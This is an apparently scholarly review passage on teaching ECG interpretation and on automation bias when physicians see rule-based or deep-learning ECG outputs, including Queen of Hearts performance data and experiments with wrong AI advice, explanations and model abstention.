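In *Mastering Electrocardiogram Interpretation Skills Through a Perceptual and Adaptive Learning Module* (2020), Krasne, Stevens and colleagues tested an online program that makes learners choose a diagnosis before it shows them the right one. The program contains 415 tracings in 15 diagnostic categories. Learners have 30 seconds to answer, and the program then shows the correct diagnosis, describes the criteria and marks the relevant waves with arrows. Categories that learners get wrong or answer slowly come back sooner. Learners finish a category when they identify three examples in a row, each within 15 seconds.

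The investigators closely examined the progress of 25 third-year medical students, whose accuracy rose from 45% before the module to 80% after it. The share of tracings they read correctly within 15 seconds rose from 26% to 63%. Both tests used tracings the students had not seen before, so the students could not have improved by remembering particular ECGs. The training took an average of 88 minutes for third-year students and 46 minutes for third-year residents.

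About a year after completing the module, trainees still did better than untrained peers at the same stage, although the difference in accuracy among third-year residents was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). The study had no control group that spent the same time on another kind of practice, so the extra hour with ECGs may explain part of the gain. Krasne and colleagues doubt that it explains all of the gain, because a year after the module trainees were about as accurate as untrained colleagues one year ahead of them. One of the investigators holds patents on this kind of training and founded a company that develops it. The module leaves out arrhythmias such as AF, so the study can't show whether similar practice would help physicians catch false AF statements.

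The gains faded by about 13 percentage points a year. At that rate, the 35-point gain in accuracy among the 25 students would disappear in just under three years, though the measurements stopped at 635 days and varied widely between students. Repeated short quizzes may slow the loss. In a conference abstract, *Improving Medical Student ECG Interpretation Skills With Spaced Repetition Quizzes*, Baker, Adams and colleagues concluded that such quizzes helped students keep their skill.

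Other methods also teach ECG reading. *Physician Training for Electrocardiogram Interpretation* (2022), a meta-analysis of 59 studies with 17,251 participants, found the largest benefit from more systematic ways of reading. In eight studies, these improved results by 0.92 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.48 to 1.37), enough to move an average reader to about the 82nd percentile. Computer-assisted teaching beat face-to-face teaching by only 0.23 standard deviations. Using some system may matter more than which one is used, since *Proposed In-Training Electrocardiogram Interpretation Competencies for Undergraduate and Postgraduate Trainees* recommends a structured reading but notes that no specific structure has been shown to improve accuracy.

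Kaye's course consisted of seven half-hour sessions led by cardiology fellows. Residents' accuracy was 74.5% afterwards, and their recognition of STEMI rose from 72% to 98%. However, they answered anonymously and the groups tested before and after the course were not identical, so individual improvement can't be measured. The number of cardiology rotations residents had done predicted their accuracy better than the number of sessions they had attended.

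### Losing a skill once held

Krasne's students lost some skill through lack of practice. Whether physicians lose skill because they rely on software is a separate question, and the best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study of physicians who had routinely used AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations before they began using AI, and in 22.4% when they later worked without it.

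The review treats this as a signal that needs further testing, because it comes from a single before-and-after study. Something else, such as the mix of patients, may have changed between the two periods. Searching a moving video for growths is also a different task from measuring waves on paper.

Researchers would struggle to repeat that study with ECGs because computer statements have been common for so long that few hospitals could supply data from before they were introduced. The low scores in Cook's meta-analysis can't replace that comparison, because nobody knows how well the same physicians would have read ECGs if their machines had never printed a diagnosis.

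### A trial that would decide it

No published trial seems to have trained learners with and without computer statements and then tested both groups unaided. *Physician Training for Electrocardiogram Interpretation* pooled comparisons of teaching formats, group sizes, teachers and reading methods, but reports none between visible and hidden computer statements. A newer trial, which finished in February 2026 and is listed on the trial-tracking website Syfrah (2026), compared AI-driven practice scenarios with ordinary lectures for 64 nurses in Egypt, but did not test the effect of a diagnosis on the tracing.

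A deciding trial would randomly assign learners to practise on the same ECGs in one of three ways:

| Group | What the learner sees | What a comparison would show |
|---|---|---|
| Statement first | The statement is on the tracing from the start | Against no statement: whether a visible answer helps or hinders learning |
| Statement after | The statement appears once she has recorded her answer | Against statement first: whether the order matters |
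| No statement | The tracing alone | Against statement after: whether the statement works as feedback |

The statements would need a realistic error rate, since a program that was always right would make the feedback look better than it is. All the learners would then read new ECGs without statements, once at the end of training and again perhaps a year later. A separate test with planted wrong statements would show whether the better readers also caught more errors. This test should cover treatment as well as diagnosis, because the wrong statement in *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making* changed the residents' recommendations more clearly than their readings.

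Such a trial would need to be larger than most of the experiments with wrong statements, but it is feasible. Scores on Kaye's eight-ECG test had a standard deviation of about 19 percentage points. At that spread, a trial would need about 235 learners per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference. Much of the spread comes from the test being short, and by a rough estimate a 40-ECG test would reduce the number to about 115 per group. A three-group trial would then need about 345 learners, before allowing for dropouts. *How can we improve teaching of ECG interpretation skills?* enrolled 493 medical students in a partly randomised trial with a later retention test.

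The harder problem is that residents assigned to learn without computer statements would still see them on their patients' ECGs every day, which would make the groups more alike and could hide a real effect. Investigators could more easily keep the groups separate by enrolling medical students who have not yet started clinical work. Alternatively, they could assign whole hospitals to display the statement either immediately or only after the resident has recorded a reading, but they would then need many hospitals.

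To study skill loss, investigators would have to start with physicians who already read ECGs well, test them unaided, and randomly assign half to work without computer interpretations for several months before testing everyone again. If the physicians who kept the interpretations fell behind the others, that would be evidence that relying on the computer weakens the skill.

### Covering the statement while learning

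Some teachers, such as Wetherell, already tell physicians to read ECGs without the computer's interpretation. *Proposed In-Training Electrocardiogram Interpretation Competencies for Undergraduate and Postgraduate Trainees* advises junior learners to make a structured assessment so that their reading is complete. Covering the computer's interpretation until they finish that assessment would fit this advice and let them use the interpretation as feedback. This is a reasonable idea, but it still needs testing.

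Hiding the computer's interpretation from a physician who is treating a patient can delay a correct warning, but a teacher can avoid that risk by using old tracings. She can cover the interpretation, ask the resident for a diagnosis and the waves that support it, and then uncover both the interpretation and the cardiologist's final reading. If she includes tracings that the software got wrong, the resident can also practise rejecting incorrect interpretations, which residents would rarely get to do with a program that is right nine times in ten.

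## Whether deep-learning models change physicians' reliance

Nearly all the evidence on how physicians respond to wrong computer statements comes from rule-based programs or from statements made up by experimenters. Newer ECG software often uses a deep-learning model, which learns from many labelled ECGs instead of following written criteria. These models can be more accurate than rule-based programs, and they can report things that no physician can see on a tracing, such as how well the heart pumps. Either difference could change how often physicians accept a wrong output.

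### How a model turns a tracing into a score

Queen of Hearts, made by the Slovak company Powerful Medical, uses raw ECG voltages to estimate whether a patient has an occlusion myocardial infarction (OMI). *AI Applications in Electrocardiography for Ischemic and Structural Heart Disease* describes its input as 2.5 seconds of 12-lead ECG, which would be 15,000 numbers at 500 readings a second per lead.

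The first part of a model like this slides short templates, called filters, along the tracing. In a simple version, a filter computes at each instant $t$

$$h_t = f\Big(b + \sum_{l=1}^{12}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} w_{l,k}\,x_{l,t+k}\Big).$$

Here $x_{l,t}$ is the voltage in lead $l$, $K$ is the length of the filter, the $w$ values are its weights, $b$ is a constant and $f$ is a simple function, often one that replaces negative results with zero. The result is high where the tracing resembles the filter, for example where the voltage rises in one lead while it falls in another. Later layers apply more filters to these results, so they can respond to longer and more complex shapes. The last layers combine the results into one score between 0 and 1.

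The developers run labelled ECGs through the model, compare each score with the label, and let an algorithm adjust the model's weights slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this many times. Queen of Hearts has about 210,000 weights, according to *From Electrocardiography to the Catheterization Laboratory*. *Improved Detection of Acute Coronary Occlusion Myocardial Infarction* (Lindow, Nyström and colleagues, 2026) reports that its developers used more than 18,000 ECGs, with angiograms as the reference. A person has to choose the score above which the output counts as OMI, and the default is 0.50.

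When a rule-based program is wrong, a physician can often look for the cause, such as a small R wave that the program mistook for a Q wave. A deep-learning model contains no rule about R waves, so even its developers may be unable to explain a particular mistake. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that such systems are sensitive to changes in the data they receive and can rely on accidental patterns in the training data.

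Wrong labels are another possible cause. If developers take their labels from final hospital reports, the model also learns from any errors that physicians accepted. For example, if a rule-based program printed a false "atrial fibrillation" and nobody corrected it, that ECG would count as a true example. Labels based on angiograms avoid this problem.

Models and rule-based programs also tend to fail on different tracings. Left bundle branch block and thickened ventricles caused many of the false STEMI statements in Hong Kong's ambulances. *An artificial intelligence model for electrocardiogram detection of occlusion myocardial infarction* (Cooper, Genova and colleagues, 2025) tested the Queen of Hearts model on the ECGs of 304 patients for whom a Houston hospital had activated its catheter laboratory. The model correctly rejected 15 of the 17 false alarms caused by thickened ventricles and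 all seven caused by left bundle branch block. It did worse on false alarms after a cardiac arrest (9 of 16 rejected) and on those with no clear explanation for the ST changes (5 of 14).

Lindow and colleagues show two tracings on which the model and a rule-based program gave conflicting results. A 68-year-old woman had an OMI that the model scored at 0.93, while the rule-based program printed a statement about early repolarisation, a harmless variant. A 62-year-old man also had an OMI. The rule-based program printed "consider acute infarct", but the model's score was 0.49, just under the threshold. Experience with the errors of rule-based programs would have given a physician no particular reason to doubt the model on the man's tracing.

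### Models and rule-based programs on the same ECGs

Lindow and colleagues applied both kinds of software to the first ECGs of 24,511 patients who came to five Swedish emergency departments with chest pain in 2017 and 2018. Of these, 467 had an OMI, which the investigators judged mainly from angiograms and troponin. The paper gives only percentages for the rule-based software, the Glasgow program, so its counts here are approximate.

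| | OMIs found | OMIs missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen of Hearts | 243 | 224 | 237 |
| Glasgow program | about 150 | about 317 | about 430 |
| STEMI criteria | 107 | 360 | 504 |

The model made about 460 errors, 38% fewer than the Glasgow program's total of about 740. But it still missed almost half of the OMIs, and about half of its alarms were false. Of the 237 false alarms, 133 were for seriously ill patients who had an infarction without a blocked artery.

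The comparison is somewhat unfair because the Glasgow program was not designed to find OMI. Three of the nine authors own shares in Powerful Medical and helped design the study, although the company ran the model without knowing the diagnoses. The study also left out patients whose STEMI an ambulance crew had already recognised, because those patients bypassed the emergency department. The remaining OMIs were probably harder to detect by any method.

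*Artificial Intelligence Detection of Occlusive Myocardial Infarction from Electrocardiograms Interpreted as “Normal”* tested the model on its 42 patients with an OMI and a "normal" ECG. The model reported OMI on 34 of the 42 first ECGs (81%). Every patient had an OMI, so the series can't show how many false alarms the model would raise. Smith included a case only after recognising the infarction on at least one of the patient's "normal" ECGs, so the series excludes infarctions that even an expert can't see.

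Cooper and colleagues compared the model with the STEMI criteria rather than with a computerized interpretation program. The model's sensitivity was 89.2%, against 68.3% for the criteria, and its specificity was 72.9%, against 51.7%. If physicians had followed the model every time, they would have avoided 86 of the 118 unnecessary activations but also called off 20 of the 186 necessary ones. *Bifascicular Block Associated With Myocardial Infarction* describes a similar American comparison of 1,032 patients, in which the model identified 92% of true STEMIs and standard interpretation identified 71%. It also reports that false activations fell from 42% to 8%, but this can only be an estimate of what would have happened if physicians had followed the model, because all of these patients had already triggered an activation.

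The model's advantage over specialists is smaller. *From Electrocardiography to the Catheterization Laboratory* reports that in the developers' test on 2,222 patients, the model detected 80.6% of OMIs and ECG specialists detected 73.0%, but the model's specificity was lower, at 93.7% compared with 95.7%. About 22% of the ECGs in that test came from patients with an OMI, so the model found roughly one more OMI for each additional false alarm. In a population like the Swedish one, where 1.9% had an OMI, the same sensitivity and specificity would mean about 14 additional false alarms for each additional OMI detected.

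*Performance of an artificial intelligence-powered smartphone application in the UK clinical settings* (Kassem, Folkes and colleagues, 2025) compared 76 physicians and paramedics with PMcardio, Powerful Medical's smartphone application, on the same ECGs. The participants averaged 67.1%, from 60% among juniors to 80% among the most senior. The application scored 76 out of 76 on each of eight diagnoses.

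The study used only eight tracings, one for each diagnosis. All 76 successes for a diagnosis come from a single ECG, whether the investigators ran the application 76 times or copied its one answer 76 times. The application was therefore right on eight of eight tracings, not 608 of 608. If its true accuracy on such tracings were 69%, hardly better than the participants' average, it would still get all eight right about 5% of the time ($0.69^8 \approx 0.05$). The ECGs also came from a public teaching website, and Kassem and colleagues acknowledge that the developers may have trained the application on them.

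The paper concludes that the application improves the accuracy of ECG interpretation, but none of the participants used it. The study compared the participants' interpretations with the application's, so it provides no evidence about what people do when they see the application's answer.

PMcardio has the CE mark, which allows its maker to sell it as a medical device in the European Union. Certification doesn't establish how physicians will respond to the software's mistakes. In the editorial *Will You Tell Them When They Are Wrong?*, Bittencourt (2025) argues that investigators should evaluate such tools by their effect on care, including how often clinicians make errors of commission and omission while using them.

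### Outputs that no physician can see on the tracing

Atrial fibrillation (AF) and infarction usually leave signs on an ECG, so a physician can compare the computer's output with the tracing. But some deep-learning models report findings that have no known sign on the tracing. *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography from scientific research to clinical application* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviews models that detect a low ejection fraction (the left ventricle pumps out too little of its blood with each beat) in people without symptoms. Other models use an ECG with a normal rhythm to identify patients who have AF at other times, or estimate a patient's risk of future illness.

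Many outputs concern conditions that physicians can see on the ECG only some of the time. High blood potassium, for example, can change the shape of the T wave, but often not visibly. In one test that Lin and colleagues cite, attending physicians detected 23.5% of cases from the ECG and a model detected 67.5%, both with a specificity of about 98%. The test set contained more abnormal cases than a clinic would see, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. Still, if a model reports high potassium and a physician sees no sign of it on the ECG, the physician has little reason to conclude that the model is wrong.

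The same difficulty arises with subtle OMIs. One of the 23 British clinicians interviewed for *Contrasting Attitudes Towards Current and Future AI Applications for Computerised Interpretation* (2024) recalled an ECG with "STEMI" printed at the top, but the clinician could find no STEMI on it. Not finding one is a fairly good reason to reject a rule-based program's statement, because the clinician can apply the same criteria as the program. If a deep-learning model reports an OMI that the clinician can't find, the model may have raised a false alarm or the clinician may have missed a subtle sign.

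Physicians cannot overread a prediction of low ejection fraction or future risk in the usual sense. They can still check that the ECG belongs to the right patient, that the electrodes were placed correctly and that the tracing is free of artefact. They can also consider whether the result fits the patient's symptoms and order a direct test, such as an ultrasound scan for ejection fraction or a blood test for potassium. Hidden AF is harder to rule out, because a patient may have no episode while wearing a monitor. No test can show that one patient's "20% risk of death within a year" was wrong. To check such a prediction, investigators have to follow many patients with that score and count how many die within a year.

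The physician therefore has to decide whether a further test is worthwhile, which depends on the positive predictive value. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 patients have a low ejection fraction, and that a model detects 85% of them and falsely flags 15% of the others. It would raise 17 correct alerts and 147 false ones, so about one alert in ten would be right. An alert may therefore justify an ultrasound scan, but not writing "heart failure" in the chart. The model would miss three patients, and a second look at their ECGs would not help them.

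The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, as Bittencourt notes, though those duties have not yet taken effect. Requiring a physician to look at every ECG would not provide that oversight when nobody can verify the model's output by looking at the tracing. The physician would need the model's error rates in patients like hers and access to the confirming test.

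### What physicians do when a model alerts them

When a physician has no reading of her own, accepting an output means acting on it. Sway is then how often physicians act when they see the alert, minus how often they take the same action when the alert is hidden. The second rate isn't zero, because physicians also order ultrasound scans for other reasons.

A randomized trial can measure the model's effect on physicians' decisions well if the model also runs silently for the control group. Suppose the model falsely flags 100 patients in each group, and physicians order a scan for 45 of those patients when they see the alert and 30 when it is hidden. Showing the false alerts would then have caused 15 unnecessary scans per 100 patients, since physicians would have ordered about 30 of the 45 scans anyway.

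Lin and colleagues report that, in several randomized trials, adding AI to clinical workflows shortened the time to critical interventions and identified patients at higher risk of bad outcomes. Faster treatment suggests physicians acted on at least some correct alerts, but it does not show how many false alerts they followed, or whether getting no alert reassured them about patients the model had missed.

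DIFOCCULT-3, a randomized trial of the Queen of Hearts model at 18 sites in Turkey, may show whether patients benefit. According to *Bifascicular Block Associated With Myocardial Infarction*, its investigators planned to enrol 6,000 patients and expected one-year results in 2026. The main outcome combines death and readmission to hospital. If the trial finds no benefit, the investigators won't be able to tell from those outcomes alone whether the model was wrong too often, physicians ignored it when it was right, or faster treatment made little difference. They would also need to compare each of the model's outputs with what the physician did.

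### Experiments with wrong model outputs

Few experiments seem to have shown physicians wrong model outputs on ECGs. *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023) reports more results from the Siena experiment, which was similar but used a simulated AI that gave a wrong diagnosis for six of the 20 ECGs. The investigators randomly assigned readers either to record a diagnosis before seeing the AI's or to see the AI's diagnosis from the start.

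This design could measure how often the AI's wrong answers swayed readers. For the six wrong diagnoses, this would be how often the group that saw the AI first gave its answer, minus how often the other group gave that answer before seeing it. The main results, however, combine accuracy on right and wrong advice, and also cover a second experiment with knee scans. Readers who saw the AI's answer first were more accurate than those who had to give their own answer before seeing it.

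That result is evidence against hiding the AI's output until the physician has recorded a reading. But the AI was right more than twice as often as it was wrong, so people who followed it more closely would score higher overall even if they also accepted more of its mistakes.

In the 2026 smartwatch study, physicians also saw incorrect automated labels, but the study compared these with correct labels instead of with no labels, so it doesn't measure how much the incorrect labels swayed physicians either.

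Bauer (2025) registered an experiment, *Effects of AI and Explainable AI in Myocardial Infarction Detection*, in which about 130 physicians and medical students were to diagnose ECGs first without help and then with a model's predicted probability of infarction, with or without highlighting on the tracing. The registration lists no results. One of the two main outcomes is how close each participant's estimate comes to the model's. Because this measure scores agreement the same whether the model is right or wrong, the investigators would have to analyse the wrong predictions separately to learn how far the model misled participants. They would also have to allow for practice, because everyone reads without the model first.

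The evidence on language models, which can discuss a case with the physician, is even less direct. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a randomized trial of diagnostic reasoning in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, although the model alone scored 92%. The physicians with access evidently did not benefit from much of its good advice. In another trial in the same review, physicians trained to use AI still followed wrong model advice. Neither result shows how physicians would respond if a language model misread an ECG.

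Indirect evidence from mammography suggests that experience only partly protects against being misled by incorrect advice. Very experienced radiologists were 82.3% accurate when the advice was correct and 45.5% accurate when it was wrong.

### Fewer errors that may be harder to catch

Bittencourt warns that more accurate models may increase automation bias, because physicians rely more on a system that seems dependable, but he presents no new data. Greater accuracy should also reduce harm by giving physicians fewer wrong interpretations to accept. Bittencourt writes that physicians failed to correct more than two thirds of the false AF statements in a 2004 study. This is apparently Bogun's study, in which physicians failed to correct the false statement in 24% of patients.

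Physicians' distrust of today's programs may protect some patients. Most of the interviewed British clinicians did not trust the programs they had, and one said that the first thing people learn is to ignore them. Emergency physicians in Hong Kong overruled most of the ambulance program's STEMI statements, which were usually wrong. If physicians trust a better model, they may check its outputs less carefully.

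Both predictions can be true at once. If a program is wrong on a share $e$ of ECGs and physicians accept a share $a$ of its errors, they accept $N \times e \times a$ errors in $N$ ECGs. Suppose that a deep-learning model halves the errors of a rule-based program, while acceptance of them rises from 40% to 80%:

| Per 1,000 ECGs | Rule-based program | Deep-learning model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 100 | 50 |
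| Share of wrong outputs accepted | 40% | 80% |
| **Errors accepted** | **40** | **40** |
| Right outputs | 900 | 950 |
| Share of right outputs rejected | 10% | 4% |
| **Right outputs rejected** | **90** | **38** |

Physicians accept 40 errors whether or not the model's errors are halved. But physicians who trust the model more would probably also reject fewer of its correct outputs. With the invented figures in the table, these rejections fall from 90 to 38, and patients are better off overall. Patients could still be worse off if the accepted errors were mainly missed infarctions and the rejected outputs were mainly minor findings.

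The 40 accepted errors also don't show how many mistakes the software caused, because some physicians would have made the same mistakes without it. Suppose that 20% would have done so on the tracings the rule-based program misread. Seeing the program's output then raises the error rate from 20% to 40% and causes 20 of the 40 accepted errors. The model's 50 wrong outputs may occur on harder tracings, where perhaps 60% of physicians would have made the same mistake alone. Seeing its output would then raise the error rate from 60% to 80%, causing 10 errors. If only 20% would have made the mistake alone, the rate would rise from 20% to 80%, and the model would cause 30 errors. A rise in acceptance could therefore mean that physicians have become less careful or that the remaining errors are on harder tracings, and only a comparison with the output hidden can distinguish between these explanations.

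The Swedish figures allow a more realistic estimate of how much acceptance would have to rise. The Glasgow program made about 1.6 times as many errors as Queen of Hearts. If physicians accepted 40% of the Glasgow program's errors, Queen of Hearts would lose its advantage once they accepted about 64% of its errors. For missed OMIs alone, the break-even point would be about 57%, because the model reduced those by a smaller proportion. Nobody saw the model's output during that study, so the study could not measure how often physicians would accept the model's errors.

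### Whether explanations help

If physicians accept wrong outputs because they can't see the reasons for them, an explanation might help. A common kind of explanation highlights the parts of the tracing that contributed most to the score. *Detecting Occlusion Myocardial Infarction with an AI-Powered ECG Model* includes examples from Queen of Hearts.

Highlighting shows where the evidence lies but not why it supports the diagnosis. *AI Applications in Electrocardiography for Ischemic and Structural Heart Disease* describes a Swedish model developed with 492,226 ECGs to detect infarctions. For STEMI, the highlighting marked the last, downward part of the T wave. For infarctions without ST elevation, it also marked the end of the PQ segment, just before the QRS complex. The usual STEMI criteria concern the ST segment, so a physician looking at the highlighted parts would have no familiar rule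 for deciding whether the model was right.

An explanation that points to a familiar sign could be more misleading. If a model mistakes early repolarisation for an OMI, it may highlight the raised ST segment, where a physician would look for an infarction. The physician would see real ST elevation there and might take it as confirmation of the model's diagnosis.

Cabitza and colleagues found that explanations either had no effect on accuracy or reduced it, which they call the "white-box paradox". In the ECG experiment, a cardiologist wrote the explanations, and 40% of them were deliberately wrong or not fully relevant. Since only 30% of the diagnoses were wrong, at least two of the 20 ECGs had a correct diagnosis with a faulty explanation. The experiment therefore gives reason to be wary of unreliable explanations, but it doesn't show that accurate ones would fail to improve accuracy.

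The form of the explanation may also matter. *Fool Me Once?* (2024), an experiment outside ECG reading, found that written explanations led clinicians to rely far too heavily on an AI's advice, though they could help when combined with highlighting on the image. Explanations were most useful when their quality matched that of the advice, so that wrong advice came with a poor explanation. A language model that writes fluent reasons for a wrong diagnosis would make wrong advice look well explained.

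### Whether abstaining helps

A model could also withhold predictions that are likely to be wrong. To test this, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 American clinicians to choose treatments in written cases of acute respiratory failure. A model gave separate predictions for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. The clinicians first treated three patients without the model. The investigators then randomly assigned them to see either all of its predictions or the message "the model defers to you" in place of those likely to mislead.

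| On the predictions likely to mislead | Correct treatment decisions | Unnecessary treatment given | Needed treatment withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| Prediction shown | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| Prediction withheld | 55% | 41% | 42% |

(The last two columns are shares of the decisions in which the patient did not need the treatment and did need it.)

Withholding the predictions removed almost all of the extra unnecessary treatment, but clinicians still left patients who needed treatment untreated about as often as when they saw the wrong prediction. Many seem to have taken a withheld prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong, although they had confirmed beforehand that it was not an opinion. Missed treatment rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice and by 2 points among those who had, but the investigators did not test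 that difference statistically.

The result might differ for an ECG model that gives only one output, since the clinicians in Jabbour's experiment could still see the model's other predictions and may have concentrated on those. The experiment also favored abstention, because the investigators used the patients' true diagnoses to decide what to withhold, so the model never showed a wrong prediction. A real model has to use its own score to decide what to withhold.

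If Queen of Hearts had abstained when it was uncertain, physicians would still have received a confident negative output for about three quarters of the infarctions it missed in each of the two studies. In the Swedish study, abstaining on scores above 0.05 but not above 0.50 would have affected 638 patients, or 2.6% of the total. That group included 57 of the 224 OMIs the model missed, and the other 167 had scores of 0.05 or less. Among the 42 patients with "normal" ECGs, the model missed the OMI on eight first ECGs and reported "not OMI" with high confidence on six of them.
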